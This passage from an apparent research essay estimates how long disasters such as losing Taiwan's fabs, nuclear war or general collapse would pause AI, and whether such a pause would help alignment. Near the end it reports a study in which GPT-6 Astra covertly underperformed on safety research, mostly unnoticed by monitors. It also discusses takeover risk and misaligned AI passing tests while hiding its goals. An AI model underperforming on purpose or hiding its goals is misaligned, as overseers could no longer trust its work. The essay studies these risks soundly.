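| Texas freeze, 2021 | Samsung's fab in Austin, which lost power | 6 weeks |
| Fire in Japan, 2021 | a fab belonging to Renesas, a maker of chips for cars | 3 months |
| Japan earthquake, 2011 | the same Renesas site, with heavy damage | 6 months |

Even the heavily damaged site recovered within months, but it had a lot of help. Carmakers and other customers sent up to 2,500 people a day to repair it in 2011, and suppliers outside the disaster area could replace broken machines. TSMC would have fewer people to call on if a war damaged all its Taiwanese fabs at once. Fabs are also sensitive to brief power cuts. In December 2020, a one-hour outage at a Taiwanese memory fab affected 10% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

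These cases are a better guide to a blockade than to an invasion. Suppose China stopped ships from reaching Taiwan for six months and then let them through. The fabs would have run short of fuel and materials, but they and their engineers would have survived. The fabs might restart within weeks or a few months, and the first new chips would appear four to six months after that. The interruption would then last a little over a year.

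### How long new fabs take

If bombs destroyed the fabs, recovery would depend on building new ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study which found that 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* assumes three to five years.

The longer range fits TSMC's recent experience better. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. Output was still rising in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). A TSMC fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes much less advanced chips, took a little over two and a half years.

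A finished building saves a lot of time. Chen reported that TSMC would start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC hopes to make chips there in volume about a year later, in the second half of 2027. After a war, half-built fabs like this one would probably be the fastest source of new supply.

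A finished building still needs machines, which toolmakers can't make quickly. In late 2022, even without a war, buyers of some chipmaking machines were waiting 24 to 30 months. ASML had made about 150 EUV machines by then and expected to ship 55 that year. If half of the 150 had been in Taiwan, ASML would have needed about 16 months to replace them at that rate.

It would take longer now. ASML has shipped roughly 50 machines a year since 2022, so the world probably has more than 300. Replacing half of them at that rate would take about three years, even if ASML sold none to anyone else. Newer machines process more chips per hour, which would shorten this somewhat. ASML would also try to expand, but its specialised suppliers would have to expand too.

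The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 shows how slowly the industry expands even in peacetime. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when COVID-19 struck and couldn't get enough chips when demand for cars returned, so they made about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021. The shortage took about three years to ease, even though chipmakers stood to earn billions by filling the gap and most cars don't need advanced chips.

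### Which assumptions are out of date?

When BCG and SIA published their estimate in 2021, all of the world's capacity for 7- and 5-nanometre chips was in East Asia. TSMC now makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, and Intel has opened an advanced fab there, Fab 52. Once fully running, Fab 52 should be able to process about 40,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs from which fabs cut chips), according to a report described by TrendForce. TSMC typically builds its fabs in units that each process about 20,000 wafers a month.

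More fabs are coming. In July 2026, TSMC committed to at least four more fabs, as well as packaging plants, in the United States, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). It broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. In Japan, a young company, Rapidus, aims to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

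All this is still much less than Taiwan makes. TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometre chips alone was reportedly about 150,000 wafers a month in 2022, and it has since added two newer generations. The United States will have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced processors by 2032, according to an industry projection summarised in Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*. The Stimson Center thinks American fabs are unlikely to replace Taiwan's production in the foreseeable future.

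But AI developers don't need as many chips as Taiwan makes. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses a figure of about 50 large AI chips per wafer, so a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month could make about 12 million a year. The same paper estimates that Nvidia was making about a million a year in early 2023. Nvidia's data-centre sales have grown more than tenfold since then, so one such fab could no longer meet all its needs. The fab could still supply a substantial share of them if the American government gave AI priority over phones and laptops.

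This possibility used to look even more promising. The paper estimated that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the world's most advanced wafers, so fabs could in theory make about a hundred times as many of its chips if they made nothing else. AI's expansion has already used up a good part of that room for growth.

Switching production between companies would also take time. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out that one manufacturer's processors are not direct substitutes for another's. Each company's fabs have their own design rules, so Nvidia's engineers would have to rework its TSMC designs before Intel could make the chips. That could take a year or more.

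Packaging may be the tightest bottleneck in the short run, because most of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity is still in Taiwan. TSMC roughly doubled that capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, which suggests that new packaging lines can open faster than new fabs, although TSMC had all its usual suppliers at the time.

This suggests that if a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs but spared those in the United States and South Korea, the supply of AI chips might take one to four years to return to its pre-war level. Recovering in one year would require giving AI absolute priority at the surviving fabs and expanding packaging very quickly. Four years is more likely if the world has to wait for new fabs and EUV machines. A war that also destroyed South Korea's fabs would eliminate most of the supply of memory that AI chips need, and recovery could take much longer.

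### Existing chips would keep running

Breckenfeld said that if Taiwan's fabs stopped, "you only have the chips you already have", and cloud computing would basically stop growing. But AI developers would still have all their data centres and could keep training models in them.

Suppose the world's AI compute stands at 100 and would double every year without a war, so that chipmakers would add 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. A war stops all new supply for the first two years, while 5% of existing chips fail each year. In the third year, chipmakers start again by adding the 100 they had planned for the first.

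| | Compute without the war | Compute with the war |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the war | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 200 | 95 |
| After 2 years | 400 | 90 |
| After 3 years | 800 | 190 |
| After 4 years | 1,600 | 390 |

If compute would have doubled each year without the war and 5% of chips fail each year, then after two years without new chips developers still have about 90% of their compute, but only (0.95/2)², or about 23%, of what they would otherwise have had. In general, if compute would have grown at a rate *g* a year, a fraction *d* of chips fails each year, and supply stops for *T* years, compute falls to ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*))^*T* of its expected level.

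The delay is just over two years, about the same as the interruption. If 10% of chips failed each year instead of 5%, the delay at the end of the interruption would be only about two months longer. The level of output when production restarts matters much more. If chipmakers restarted with an output of 50 instead of 100, and then doubled it each year, the delay would grow towards three years.

If the war removed 62% of new AI chips rather than all of them, compute would still double in two years, to about 200. Without the war it would have quadrupled, so the delay would be about one year. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Taiwan makes a larger share of AI chips than of advanced processors in general.

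Bombing data centres would instead cause a large immediate loss that fades quickly. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, doubling every year, and a war destroys half of it but leaves the fabs alone. Developers would at first be a year behind. One year later they would have 150 units instead of 200, a delay of about five months, and after two years the delay would be just over two months. The delay shrinks because new chips soon provide more compute than all the chips that existed before the war. A war would therefore have to destroy fabs, not just data centres, to hold AI back for years.

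The delay in AI would probably be shorter than the delay in compute. Researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips, and developers could move chips from serving customers to training new models.

The Chinese AI developer Moonshot gives a rough idea of how losing access to chips could affect a company that makes leading models. It relies partly on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for chips that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies in this way. If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

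That would be a severe slowdown but not a halt, although Moonshot would still have better-supplied competitors to learn from.

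## How long would recovery take after a nuclear war or a general collapse?

No disaster has wrecked every industrial country at once, so nobody has measured how long recovery would take. Estimates range from about ten years, in an optimistic Cold War model of the American economy after a nuclear attack, to 33,000 years if the survivors had to start again from hunting and gathering. They differ mainly in whether they assume that enough industry and skilled people survive to rebuild before the knowledge is lost.

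### What Cold War economists expected

In 1963 the economist Jack Hirshleifer surveyed historical disasters for RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. He concluded in *Economic Recovery* (1965) that survivors of a nuclear war would face a period of hardship, but that history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery.

Hirshleifer later summarised the historical evidence in an article for the online economics library Econlib. The bombing of Hamburg in 1943 destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Within a few months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity. But the rest of Germany took in refugees and kept supplying the city, and after a large nuclear war there might be nobody to do that.

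Russia's collapse after the 1917 revolution is a better comparison, because it affected a whole society. Industrial output fell to 20% of its pre-war level. Hirshleifer blamed this mostly on the new government's attempt to do without markets and money. Officials seized grain, so farmers had little reason to grow more than they needed. Hungry workers left the cities, and factories then made even fewer goods that farmers might want. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people between 1917 and 1920. The 1963 survey had already identified threats to property and the breakdown of money as causes of collapse that do no visible damage (passage reprinted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2021).

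In 1921 the Soviet government allowed private trade again. By 1923 industrial output was 75% above its 1920 level and farm output was up 17%, according to Essential Scholars (2023). But industrial output in 1920 was only about a fifth of its pre-war level, so the 75% rise brought it to about 35%. It did not regain its 1913 level until about 1926. The change of policy was not the only cause of the recovery, because the civil war had also just ended when it began.

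Other economists tried to model a nuclear attack directly. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987) reviewed about three decades of this work for the American government's emergency agency. Many of the studies used input-output models, which list how much each industry needs from the others and calculate what the surviving factories could make. Most of the results were encouraging. A 1967 study modeled an attack that killed 90 million Americans and destroyed over a third of the country's capital stock, and found that the survivors could still live about as well as Americans had in the late 1950s. A 1973 study found that national output could return to its pre-attack level within a decade, even after the heavier attacks it considered.

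These models assumed that factories would keep using the same mix of inputs as in peacetime, and that money, law and markets would still work. Some also left out cheap but essential items, such as the heat-resistant bricks that line furnaces. Hill called for more research on electronic control devices, because many industries depended on them and important parts came largely from two regions of the United States.

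### Can recovery fail to start?

The Office of Technology Assessment was more pessimistic in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for a Senate committee. It expected conditions after an all-out Soviet attack to get worse before they got better. Survivors could live at first off stocks of food, fuel and spare parts, but before these ran out they would have to produce enough to cover what they consumed and replace what wore out. Winter (1963) had studied the same problem for RAND in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* and tried to judge how heavy an attack would make a country unlikely to manage this without preparation.

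Recovery may fail if the damage exceeds a certain level. Suppose survivors need 100 units of goods a year, including replacements, but can make only 80. If production rises steadily by 10 units a year, they close the gap in two years and use up 20 units of stockpiled goods. If production starts at 60, closing the gap takes four years and 80 units from the stockpile. Because doubling the initial shortfall quadruples the stocks they need, a moderately heavier attack could prevent a recovery that would otherwise have succeeded.

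If the stocks run out first, people have to consume less. Hungry workers and worn-out machines then produce less, which forces consumption down again. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this spiral would eventually stop, but possibly only at "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". It gave no probability, because nobody knew how to estimate the likelihood of industrial collapse. A 1980 model that Hill reviewed also had a threshold beyond which the psychological effects of the damage prevented recovery.

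These studies are out of date in two ways. They were written before scientists began warning, in the early 1980s, of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. On the other hand, the world now has only about a quarter as many nuclear warheads as in 1979. Forecasting has not improved much. According to research described in *End time economics*, current economic models are poor at predicting the effects of even a single nuclear explosion on a city.

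The ten-year estimate is probably too short for AI, even if it is right about the economy. A country could regain its old output by growing food, building houses and making simple machines, and still be unable to make advanced chips. Chipmaking depends on suppliers in the United States, Europe and East Asia, so a war that wrecked all three would set the industry back far more than the loss of Taiwan's fabs alone. A pause of several decades seems more likely than one of ten years, though data centres in undamaged countries could keep running until their chips failed.

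### Starting again from hunting and gathering

Luisa Rodriguez estimated how long recovery would take after a much worse collapse. In her scenario, a catastrophe kills 90% to 99.9% of people, the survivors fail to rebuild within their lifetimes, and their descendants lose both industry and farming. She wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong.

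Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has only started once, in Britain. The estimate treats it as a matter of chance, with the same probability in every year. If the average wait is *m* years, the probability that a farming society has industrialised after *t* years is

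1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

Rodriguez's best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, roughly how long it took the first time. This is meant to represent half of all reruns of history having industrialised by now. (An average of 10,000 years actually implies that 63% would have done so, and 50% would need an average of about 14,400 years, but the other uncertainties are far larger.) The pessimistic guess is 90,000 years, which assumes that Britain was lucky and that only a tenth of reruns would have industrialised this soon.

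Rodriguez then estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but useful leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
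| All of these multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives the best-case guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years gives the pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the best-case guess would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The ranges also leave out the role of chance in the first step. By Rodriguez's figures, an average wait of 10,000 years could easily mean an actual wait of anywhere from 500 to 30,000 years. The estimate is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but not for determining whether recovery would take centuries or millennia.

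### Fuel, minerals and population

Several readers replied to Rodriguez that rebuilding might be harder than building was the first time. One pointed out that people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and phosphate rock, which farmers need for fertiliser. Rodriguez had argued that plenty remains. In 2018 a single open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal. But that mine relies on enormous machines, so its output is better evidence of how much coal is left than of how fast survivors could dig it up.

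Another reader feared that expensive fuel and minerals could slow economic growth so much that the population would grow faster than output, leaving people too poor ever to industrialise. Rodriguez's method cannot account for this possibility because it assumes that industrialisation always comes eventually.

Readers also disagreed about population. One thought birth rates might stay too low to replace the dead. Another replied that the groups with the most children would soon make up most of the population. The first accepted this but noted that the shift could take a while.

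Others thought Rodriguez was far too pessimistic. One guessed that even hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years, with half of that time spent reaching the level of ancient Athens. People who knew that cannons and aircraft were possible would work hard to get them, whereas the first inventors had to discover this. Another suggested that countries which industrialised by copying others were a better guide to the speed of recovery than all of human history, though after a worldwide collapse there would be no advanced country left to copy.

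### Lost writing and lost concrete

People have lost important techniques before. Around 1200 BC, fires destroyed the palaces of Bronze Age Greece. Linear B, a script the palace scribes used mainly for keeping accounts, disappeared with the palaces. Greeks did not write again for about 400 years, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians.

Builders in western Europe largely stopped making concrete after the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century. Rodriguez dates its return to 1824, which is a little late, since British engineers were experimenting with similar materials in the 1750s. Either way, the gap lasted well over a thousand years, even though the concrete dome of the Pantheon was still standing in Rome.

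Modern knowledge is much harder to lose. The world has 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of them in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Many regions also have industry, so a region whose industry survived could teach the others, as the Phoenicians taught the Greeks.

But books may not be enough. Medieval monks copied a Roman architect's description of how to make the mortar, but builders rarely used it, probably because few people could pay for such large buildings. Chipmaking has some of the same weaknesses as Linear B. A small number of specialists know how to do it, they have never written much of it down, and it is only worth doing for rich customers.

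### Going through the dangers again

A civilisation that recovered would eventually reinvent the technologies that can destroy it. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without a nuclear war ending civilisation, but the survivors' descendants would have to avoid one again, while also managing the risks from engineered diseases and AI.

Suppose humanity has a probability *p* of destroying itself on its first attempt to get through this period. If it succeeds, there is a probability *q* that it later collapses, and then a probability *p*₂ that it destroys itself on the second attempt. The total risk is

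*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*₂

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, or 17%. If the second attempt were equally dangerous and the chance of a collapse in between were 10%, the total risk would rise by 1.4 percentage points, to about 18.4%.

That calculation is for a collapse that comes after people have safely built superintelligent AI. An involuntary pause would come before then, so a later attempt to build it would replace the first. The risk from AI would change from *p* to *p*₂, and the collapse would make AI safer only if the rebuilt civilisation handled it better than ours would have. If alignment is either easy or impossible, the delay would make no difference to the risk.

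Whether the second attempt went better would depend partly on what knowledge survived. Most alignment research is in computer files and the heads of a small number of people. Some unpowered storage drives start losing data within a few years, although files are easy to copy and the main ideas would fit on paper. But the same is true of capabilities research, and the most important ideas behind today's AI might fit into a small book. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, expects that a recovering civilisation would invest heavily in rediscovering what its predecessor knew, because there would be so much money in it. People who knew from the start that AI was possible and profitable might develop it faster than we did.

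### Would the survivors have better values?

The rebuilt civilisation's politics would also affect how it handled AI. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead have argued that a collapse would probably leave the world with worse values and less democracy, because the world today is unusually democratic by historical standards and a nuclear war might destroy the existing democracies. MacAskill also expects the survivors to be less trusting and less cooperative.

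OscarD (2026) argues in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* that pessimists are too confident. The places most likely to survive a nuclear winter include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are more democratic than most of the world. Communities that cooperate may also survive better than those that loot. OscarD had the AI model Claude assess 74 past civilisations, and Claude found about four independent origins of democracy, including ancient Greece and the Iroquois. OscarD calls this weak evidence, and expects a rebuilt world to be democratic, but probably less democratic than the world today.

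The point about geography is the most convincing, but it depends on how long recovery takes. If Australians rebuilt industry within a few decades, many of them would remember how their parliament had worked. After several thousand years, their descendants might know about it only from books, if at all.

In a reply to OscarD, a commenter called Denkenberger pointed out that if people built powerful AI while their values were still worse than ours, the AI could make those values permanent before better ones returned.

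## How long would a pause have to be to help alignment?

People who want to slow AI down have proposed pauses ranging from a few months to a hundred years. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how much of the work AI systems could do themselves. Nearly all of them assume a voluntary pause, in which alignment researchers keep their jobs and computers. An involuntary pause would probably have to last longer to do as much good.

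### Plans for up to ten years

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how much time different levels of political will would provide for safety work before someone builds the next, more dangerous level of AI. Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely and get about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months over its competitors to work on safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and little support, and under Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort.

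In Greenblatt's judgement, the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If the whole difference came from time, each of the ten years would remove almost seven percentage points of risk, compared with the one point a year guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* But governments and companies also invest heavily in safety under Plan A and barely try under Plan E. A disaster might provide ten years without any of that effort, so it probably wouldn't lower the risk by the full 68 points.

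*AI 2040*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed version of the ten-year plan, which it also calls Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

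AI development would stop for only part of those ten years. After the shutdown, companies would slowly train better models until the mid-2030s, when AI systems would outperform the best human experts. Governments would hold AI at that level until researchers were confident that they could align something smarter. Companies would publish everything about their research except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that outsiders could check their safety work. The world economy would also grow about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s. Alignment researchers would have few of these advantages after a disaster.

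Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) why a pause of a few months would probably not be enough. Engineers usually make things safe by testing them and fixing what fails, but a clever misaligned AI could behave well in tests and reveal its goals only when it was too late. Developers will probably also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design. Safety features may use extra compute, which would make each round of training take longer.

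Kokotajlo expects alignment research to take more than a year and is not sure that a decade would be enough. On this view, a disaster that stopped AI for ten years and left only humans to do the research would probably not be long enough. But if developers first built AI systems that were aligned and as good as human researchers, a billion of them thinking a hundred times faster than people might finish within a few years.

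Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments followed Plan A. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for a plan of the same length, though Greenblatt counted only AI takeovers. *AI 2040* puts the chance that governments adopt anything like its plan at 5–20%.

### Plans for decades or longer

Some people think ten years is far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI with no end date. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest genetically engineering a team of brilliant people to help the world through the transition to it.

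*AI 2040* also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would halt the development of more capable AI. The version it favours would last at least three to five years and be followed by very slow progress. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project released the scenario, a contributor from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, preferred a version that would gain more than 25 years, and thought that strictly limiting the supply of compute, without trying to stop better algorithms, might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter wanted general-purpose AI to stop improving as soon as possible, while the economy spent 50 to 100 years absorbing the models of 2026.

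One commenter wanted to use a long pause to make people more intelligent, and thought that we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least forty years, since society would not accept the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up. Cleverer people might also build superintelligence sooner. A disaster would be a poor way to gain time for this project, because it would probably disrupt genetics research too.

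Another commenter hoped that politics would improve, and that in a century the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. To make the pause last, governments would destroy many of the world's AI chips, the advanced fabs and their equipment, and disperse the engineers. If the agreement then broke down, the commenter guessed, without any calculation, that developers working at full speed would still need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models. Of all the proposals, this one's effects would be the most like those of a disaster. The estimate is much longer than the one to four years by which losing Taiwan's fabs might delay AI developers, because no advanced chipmaker would survive anywhere.

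The paper's main objection to a long halt is that international agreements break down. One author puts the chance that a deal collapses or stops working properly within five years at 35–40%. If the risk stayed that high, a deal would have about a one in ten chance of lasting 25 years. If it failed early, researchers would have learned less than under Plan A, because they would have had only older AI systems to study and to help them. A pause caused by ruined fabs doesn't depend on an agreement, but it would end when the fabs reopened, whether or not alignment was ready.

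### Could a pause make alignment harder?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that alignment researchers learn mostly by trying their methods on real models, so a pause would deprive them of the more capable models they need. Belrose thought they had made little progress before large language models existed, when they had to rely on theory. Belrose also expected chips and algorithms to keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended, and warned that development could move to countries that cared less about safety.

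Others in the field have similar doubts. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarizes interviews in which people were asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. There was no consensus, but advocating an unhelpful pause was among the most common answers.

But some alignment researchers hardly need models at all. According to one reply to *AI 2040*, compute is useless for the kind of largely theoretical work done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and will probably remain so for decades. If this work is what matters, a disaster that destroyed data centres would hold back capabilities research while alignment researchers carried on, much as Japan's theoretical physicists carried on without their cyclotrons.

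Belrose's point about testing is weaker now than it was in 2023, because existing models already show some of the behaviour that alignment researchers worry about. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and its researchers could not find the exact cause. Researchers could probably spend years on such problems before they ran out of things to learn from today's models. But they would need working data centres, so Belrose's argument still applies to a disaster that destroys most of the world's compute.

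The argument about a leap forward also applies to some newer plans. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under the plan in *AI 2040*, governments would hold back software while total compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve much faster than it would have without a pause. Kokotajlo answers that countries should destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

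An involuntary pause could have the same problem, depending on its cause. A war that destroyed fabs would leave developers with few new chips to use when research resumed. But if investors stopped funding AI research while fabs kept making better chips for other customers, progress could jump as soon as funding returned.

### What does waiting cost?

Bostrom objects that people die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Suppose that the average person now has 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 with the medicine that superintelligence could provide. If building it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

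(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But that compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and people could instead wait for it to become safer. An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Ignoring smaller effects, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5% of its current value. The table assumes that a year of alignment work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

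| Risk now | Risk a year later | Relative gain in the chance of success | Worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 10% | yes |
| 20% | 18% | 2.5% | about break-even |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% | no |

In most versions of Bostrom's fuller model, the best delay is at most a few years. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace, because people don't need to wait long if safety improves very fast and gain little by waiting if it hardly improves at all. Higher mortality shortens the best delay, so the survivors of a disaster might have more reason to hurry than we do, especially if disease or hunger were still killing many of them.

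These results depend on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper does not work out which timing would minimize the risk to humanity as a whole. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

This difference in values explains much of the disagreement about the length of a pause. Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year for the harm from waiting is 25,000 times the one in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, whose basic calculation included only natural dangers to humanity as a whole. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can accept a pause of decades that would look terrible to someone who cares mainly about the people who would die during it.

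### Why timing matters as much as length

Bostrom expects alignment research to speed up sharply once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Researchers could then test AGI itself and use it as a research assistant, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which lessons will carry over. Bostrom's model assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. The best pause therefore often begins when AGI is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases, it would be better to speed up AI development until then.

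The burst of progress is an assumption of the model, but others have reached a similar view. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its competitors. Under the plan, the company should normally pause once its AI systems are capable enough to take over both AI research and technical safety work. Pausing earlier would use up its lead while AI could do less of the safety work, and if it went further, its systems would probably produce research faster than people could check it. The company may have to stop sooner if it can't control its AI systems at that level. According to the plan, a takeover by misaligned AI may still be the most likely outcome, because a lead of a few months is so short.

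A simple way to combine length and timing is

alignment work done = length of the pause × speed-up from AI × share of alignment research that continues

Suppose AI makes alignment researchers ten times as productive. A six-month pause in which they all keep working would then produce as much alignment research as five ordinary years. A disaster that stops AI development for five years and leaves half of the researchers working, without AI assistants, would produce only two and a half years' worth. The tenfold figure is invented, but any large speed-up makes a short, well-timed pause better than a much longer one that comes too early.

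AI was already doing a substantial share of research in late 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR reported that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

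AI was worse at original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

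AI may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment. In OpenAI's study of GPT-6 Astra, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers described the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when they described matching tasks as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to refuse many of these tasks openly. Still, a company that paused so that its AI could do safety research would need to know whether the AI was performing as well as it could.

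By this reasoning, a pause at the end of 2026 would come somewhat too early. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so the best time to pause may be only a couple of years away. A disaster would happen at that time only by chance, and a war that destroyed data centres then would take away the AI assistants just as they became most useful. An involuntary pause would help most if it stopped the supply of new chips at about that time but left existing data centres running. Even then, capabilities researchers could use the same AI systems to find better algorithms, unless governments or companies reserved those systems for alignment.

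The table lists the proposed lengths and the conditions attached to them.

| Length | Who proposes or estimates it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Belrose | alignment researchers keep getting better models to test |
| 2–9 months | Greenblatt, Plan C | the leading company spends its lead on safety |
| Up to 12 months | *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* | the pause starts when AI can take over safety research |
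| Months to a few years | Bostrom | AGI already exists, and only people alive now count |
| 1–3 years | Greenblatt, Plan B | the US government secures the lead time |
| At least 3–5 years | authors of *AI 2040*, Plan S | a full international halt, then very slow progress |
| About 10 years | Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, Plan A | countries cooperate, and AI helps with alignment |
| Probably more than 10 years | Kokotajlo | only humans do the research |
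| 15–30 years | the Lightcone contributor | strict limits on compute, while algorithms keep improving |
| More than 25 years | the Lightcone contributor | a full halt that lasts |
| 50–100 years | a commenter on *AI 2040* | general-purpose AI stays near its 2026 level |
| No end date | Yudkowsky and Soares | a worldwide ban that governments enforce |

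## Would the pauses that history suggests be long enough?

Most disasters would probably not pause AI for long enough. On rough assumptions, a severe pandemic or the loss of Taiwan's fabs would give alignment researchers less than an extra year of work. A general war could give them several extra years or take away a few, depending mostly on how many of them could keep working. A general collapse would probably leave alignment worse off, even though it would stop AI for decades.

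Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much alignment work a disaster would add or remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts a year of delay as a year of alignment work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates the odds that a disaster delays AI past a fixed date, but does not cover alignment. A rough estimate needs only five inputs. Most of these are guesses, so the results illustrate how the inputs interact and are not a forecast.

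### From a pause to a gain in alignment work

- *T* is how many years capabilities research stalls.
- *H* is how many years remained before dangerous AI when the disaster struck.
- *C* is how many of those years developers save afterwards through faster progress.
- *a* is the rate of alignment research during the pause, as a share of its former rate.
- *b* is the same share after the pause.

Without a disaster, alignment researchers do *H* years of work before dangerous AI arrives. With one, they first work at the reduced rate *a* for *T* years. Developers then need only *H* − *C* more years to reach dangerous AI, and alignment researchers work at rate *b* during that time. Subtracting the *H* years of work they would have done anyway leaves

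gain = *aT* + *b*(*H* − *C*) − *H* = *aT* − *bC* − (1 − *b*)*H*

The first term, *aT*, is the work they do during the pause. The second is the work they lose because developers catch up, and the third is the work they lose because their field is still weakened.

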